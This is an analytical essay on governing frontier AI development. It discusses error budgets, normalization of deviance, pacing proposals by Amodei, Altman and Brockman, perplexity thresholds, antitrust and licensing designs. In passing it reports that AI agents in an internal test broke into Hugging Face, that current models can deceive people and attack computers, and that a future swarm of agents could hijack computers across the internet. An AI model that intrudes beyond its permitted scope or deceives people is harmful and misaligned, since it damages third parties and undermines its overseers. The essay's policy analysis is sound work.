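The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued in 2018 that in high-risk uses, people and the AI system they work with must function together as a high-reliability organization. He based his advice on Weick and Sutcliffe's five habits. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that companies that build AI reward maintenance as well as new products, investigate failures without looking for a culprit, and give critics the job of questioning safety claims.

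Software companies already have a version of these habits, which Google calls site reliability engineering. Its main tool is the error budget. If a team promises that a service will work 99.9 percent of the time, its budget is about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once outages use up those minutes, developers stop launching new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can often override the rule, but they have to explain the decision afterwards.

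An AI company could apply an error budget to unexplained behavior in testing and postpone its next training run after a certain number of incidents. But Kroll and colleagues think the error budget works because managers agreed in advance to value a reputation for reliability, which is in the company's long-term interest. Where safety conflicts with both the company's short-term and long-term interests, they think the commitment has to come from outside, for example through regulation.

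They also warn against treating culture as something to install, like an operating system. A good culture makes it acceptable for a junior employee to stop a launch, but the launch stays stopped only if the organization has already decided to accept the loss. Appointing an official critic doesn't guarantee much either, since in experiments, people assigned to play devil's advocate had limited influence when the others knew they were playing a part. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department's test showed that higher interest rates could badly hurt the bank. The department then changed the model's assumptions, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

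Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to how AI companies are organized in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. The title comes from Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* disaster. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, but each safe landing made the next launch easier to approve. By January 1986, the engineers who wanted to delay the launch had to prove it was unsafe.

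Barkett and colleagues think the same can happen at an AI company that completes every test its safety framework requires. Each release without a catastrophe makes the next one look safer, but a short run of such releases is weak evidence of safety. Even if every release carried the same risk, ten without a catastrophe would be compatible with a risk of up to about 26 percent per release, at 95 percent confidence. The risk probably isn't constant, because each model is more capable than the last.

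Their evidence comes from three famous accidents, so it shows how organizations drift toward disaster but not how often. They admit they have no proof of such drift at AI companies, but they suggest a way to look for it. Changes to a company's safety framework should follow new information about risks if the company is learning, and moves by competitors if it is drifting. The record so far is mixed. Anthropic's February 2026 revision tied pausing to its lead over competitors, but OpenAI announced its planned revision after the Hugging Face intrusion.

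Barkett and colleagues recommend safety teams whose bosses aren't responsible for launch dates, and written answers to every safety objection. They also want outside evaluators who don't need a company's money or permission. Kroll and colleagues want protection for employees who report hazards and penalties for companies that ignore them. Both groups value a good internal culture, but neither expects it to last without outside support.

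### Will customers and recruits demand safety?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that market forces will make models safe. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, makes a similar argument, according to celebsover50's *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She compared Anthropic's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker publishing crash tests, and said that no customer asks for a less safe product.

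The market probably rewards safety work that customers notice. But car buyers can compare ratings because independent organizations run the same crash tests on many cars, whereas an AI company decides which of its model's weaknesses to study and publish. Crash tests also mainly protect people in the car. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal OpenAI test, so there was no dissatisfied customer who could switch to a competitor.

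Her brother Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) relies on a different kind of "market-like forces", which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is plausible because a few experts have skills scarce enough to let them choose their employer, but he is describing his own strategy and gives no figures.

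Anthropic's promise in September to admit outside evaluators is a partial test of whether AI companies will act without binding rules. OpenAI soon made the same promise, but thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has. Outsiders may take months to find out whether a company has adopted a practice, even though it can match a rival's promise in a day.

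Amodei concedes that leading the industry helps a company set an example but also speeds up the race. thezvi doubts that the example justifies the faster race, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

### What Amodei, Altman and Brockman ask for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), Amodei wrote that AI's growing ability to build its successors and the Hugging Face intrusion had convinced him that the industry should slow down. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

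Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behavior from the weaker models available then. Current models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers now have such behavior to study. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he wants companies to spend the time improving operations, alignment, testing, and methods of seeing what happens inside a model. Operations alone could take up much of that time. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 of its own security weaknesses.

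The September essay proposed evaluators inside every company, then joint limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement with China. On November 30 Amodei outlined a law with five parts, which Mynavi News describes in detail:

1. Companies assess the risks of a model when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. They also publish serious incidents.
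2. A government agency or licensed third party tests models and audits companies. Officials can block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with almost the same access as employees.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Officials can extend the wait.
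5. Officials can stop the training or release of a model that has reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards.

The law would cover companies at or near the frontier. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that followed every rule would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

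A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They want limits on how much smarter than people AI can become, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before its models passed each threshold.

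Their argument about competition resembles the worked example of the racing firm. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes them as saying that shared standards are needed so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

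OpenAI's preferred measure for the thresholds is perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ),

where *N* is the number of pieces and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and a better predictor scores lower.

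Perplexity depends on how a company splits up the text. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, so each has a summed −ln *p* of 3,000. If one company treats each word as a piece, its model scores e³, or about 20. If the other splits the passage into 1,300 pieces, its model scores about 10. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare across companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay below a perplexity threshold and still make its model much more capable. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because the figures come from its internal code.

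Diario TI also points out that OpenAI's proposal gives governments no specific role and doesn't explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei's plan puts officials in charge, but part of it lets them block a model only if the risk is unacceptable, so they may have to prove that it is. OpenAI's plan puts the burden of proof on the company but doesn't say who would judge the proof. A law could put the burden on the company and have officials judge the proof, which would correct the problem Barkett and colleagues saw at NASA, where the people urging caution had to prove their case.

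Employees of AI companies raised the issue before the executives' essays. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", was public by August, and Amodei's September essay used its title and linked to it. Employees can put more pressure on AI companies than most customers can, because competitors would be glad to hire many of them. But a letter is not binding, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may make others more careful about what they say in public.

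### Who gains from the rules?

David Sacks, an investor who advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulation that favored it. Fortune (2026) reports his later complaint that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver's license offices known for long queues. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Anthropic Armageddon* makes the same charge, comparing the situation to brand-name drugmakers designing the approval process for generics and making it too expensive for generic manufacturers.

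People can object in good faith that regulation favors large companies. Compliance costs a large company about as much as a small one, so it takes up a larger share of the small company's revenue. Reason (2025) argues that regulation would therefore benefit only rich incumbents such as Anthropic. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.03 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 40 percent for a company with $50 million in revenue.

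Amodei replies that it depends on what the regulation contains. In a post archived by The Code, he points out that California's SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic has asked for more rigorous tests of frontier models than of weaker ones. This addresses the problem of fixed costs well but creates a safety problem, because a model's danger depends on its abilities, not its maker's revenue. If the best downloadable models stay close behind the leading ones, exempt companies may soon release models with abilities that the law treated as dangerous in a leading company's models.

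Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its motives don't settle whether the rules are good. In the worked example, the rule that made both firms wait was profitable for them and safer for everyone else. It is more useful to ask which companies each rule would hold back. A 60-to-90-day wait after a major advance would mainly hold back the leader and give its rivals time to catch up, so greed would be an odd reason for a leader to lobby for it. A power to block releases would be harder on companies that let anyone download their models, and the Washington Examiner sees this as part of Amodei's plan to suppress competition. But there is also a safety reason for being stricter with these companies, since they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

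### What officials can know

Barkett and colleagues point out that people learn to evaluate the most advanced models by building them, so the companies' lead in knowledge grows each year. Officials may then have to rely on documents the companies write. thezvi doubts that a law could require risk reports that Meta or xAI would find hard to game. He adds that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate one that it takes more seriously. Kroll and colleagues call the general problem symbolic compliance, and warn that a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none.

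Diablo Canyon reported its problems even to inspectors who knew less than its staff, because hiding them was likely to have worse consequences. Inspectors of AI companies would similarly need enough knowledge to catch some lies and enough power to impose serious penalties for them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed a system that rates and assigns evaluators, so that companies can't pick the most lenient one. This resembles the experiment in Gujarat, except that factories there no longer paid their auditors directly.

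Powerful officials can also make mistakes. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. But Amodei wants officials to follow clear procedures before they block a model, and a company could presumably challenge them in court. The Davis-Besse case shows the opposite danger, that officials hesitate to use their power.

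### Rivals abroad and antitrust law

A national law binds only companies within the country's reach. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that made two major advances a year and waited 60 to 90 days after each would spend four to six months of every year waiting. If each month of waiting cost a month of progress, and Chinese companies kept their pace, the lead would disappear in one to three years.

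The actual loss would be smaller, because the wait would stop only research that uses the new model to develop more capable successors. Better security could also protect the lead by making models harder to steal. Amodei wants stricter controls on exports to China to offset the rest, and thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests. But Amodei told Good Morning America that a full pause would need the agreement of every important AI developer, including those in hostile countries, and a way to check that they complied. He added that he doesn't trust China "at all".

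American companies also can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as deals between competitors to fix prices or limit output, and judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs their effects on competition. A society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding among members by arguing that price competition would lead to careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978, and the argument for a joint slowdown in AI is similar.

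The antitrust problem is practical, because a leading AI company has said that it would expect to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. According to a Lawfare article, the antitrust risk is most acute in a coordinated pause. An earlier Lawfare article on cooperation between the companies suggests remedies including new legislation and guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. Amodei also asks for limited exemptions. A law ordering every company to wait would avoid most of the difficulty, because the companies would be obeying Congress rather than a private agreement. Antitrust law is therefore a bigger obstacle to OpenAI's plan than to Amodei's.

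### Four designs

| Design | What it needs | What the AI industry lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Outsiders who can see a breach and make it costly | Visible breaches, and customers who leave because of them |
| Industry peer body | Members who fear each other's accidents, share information and have a regulator behind them | Freedom from competition for the same customers, and an official who can close a member down |
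| Enforced self-regulation | A regulator who can judge and reject a company's rules, and a compliance group that must report when managers overrule it | The power to reject a safety framework, and a duty to report overruling |
| Licensing | An agreed standard, fast decisions by experts, and legal power to refuse | All of these, and control over foreign developers |

Voluntary commitments suit precautions that also protect a company's own business, such as guarding a model's weights. These commitments cost little and a company can improve them quickly, but it can weaken them just as quickly.

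Some of the conditions for a peer body already exist. There are only a handful of frontier companies, and Amodei has urged each of them to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, which is how the utilities came to think after Three Mile Island. But many of the nuclear industry's inspectors were on loan from other utilities, and an Anthropic engineer who inspected OpenAI's training methods would learn things that Anthropic could use against OpenAI. Independent evaluators could inspect instead, but someone would still need the power to act if a company ignored a bad report.

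Enforced self-regulation needs the smallest change, because the companies already write safety frameworks and California already requires the largest to follow theirs. A legislature would have to add a regulator's approval of the frameworks and Braithwaite's duty to report. The companies would then have a reason to submit modest rules they could easily keep, so the regulator would have to know when to ask for stricter ones.

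Licensing gives officials the most power, and it could also give outsiders the kind of hearing that Mothers for Peace used. It would have to be much faster than nuclear licensing, because AI companies replace their models every few months. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, so a test that was demanding when adopted could soon become trivial. An agency could decide in weeks only if its evaluators had followed the model since the start of training. Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait would give them some time to finish, but the agency would first have to hire or license qualified people.
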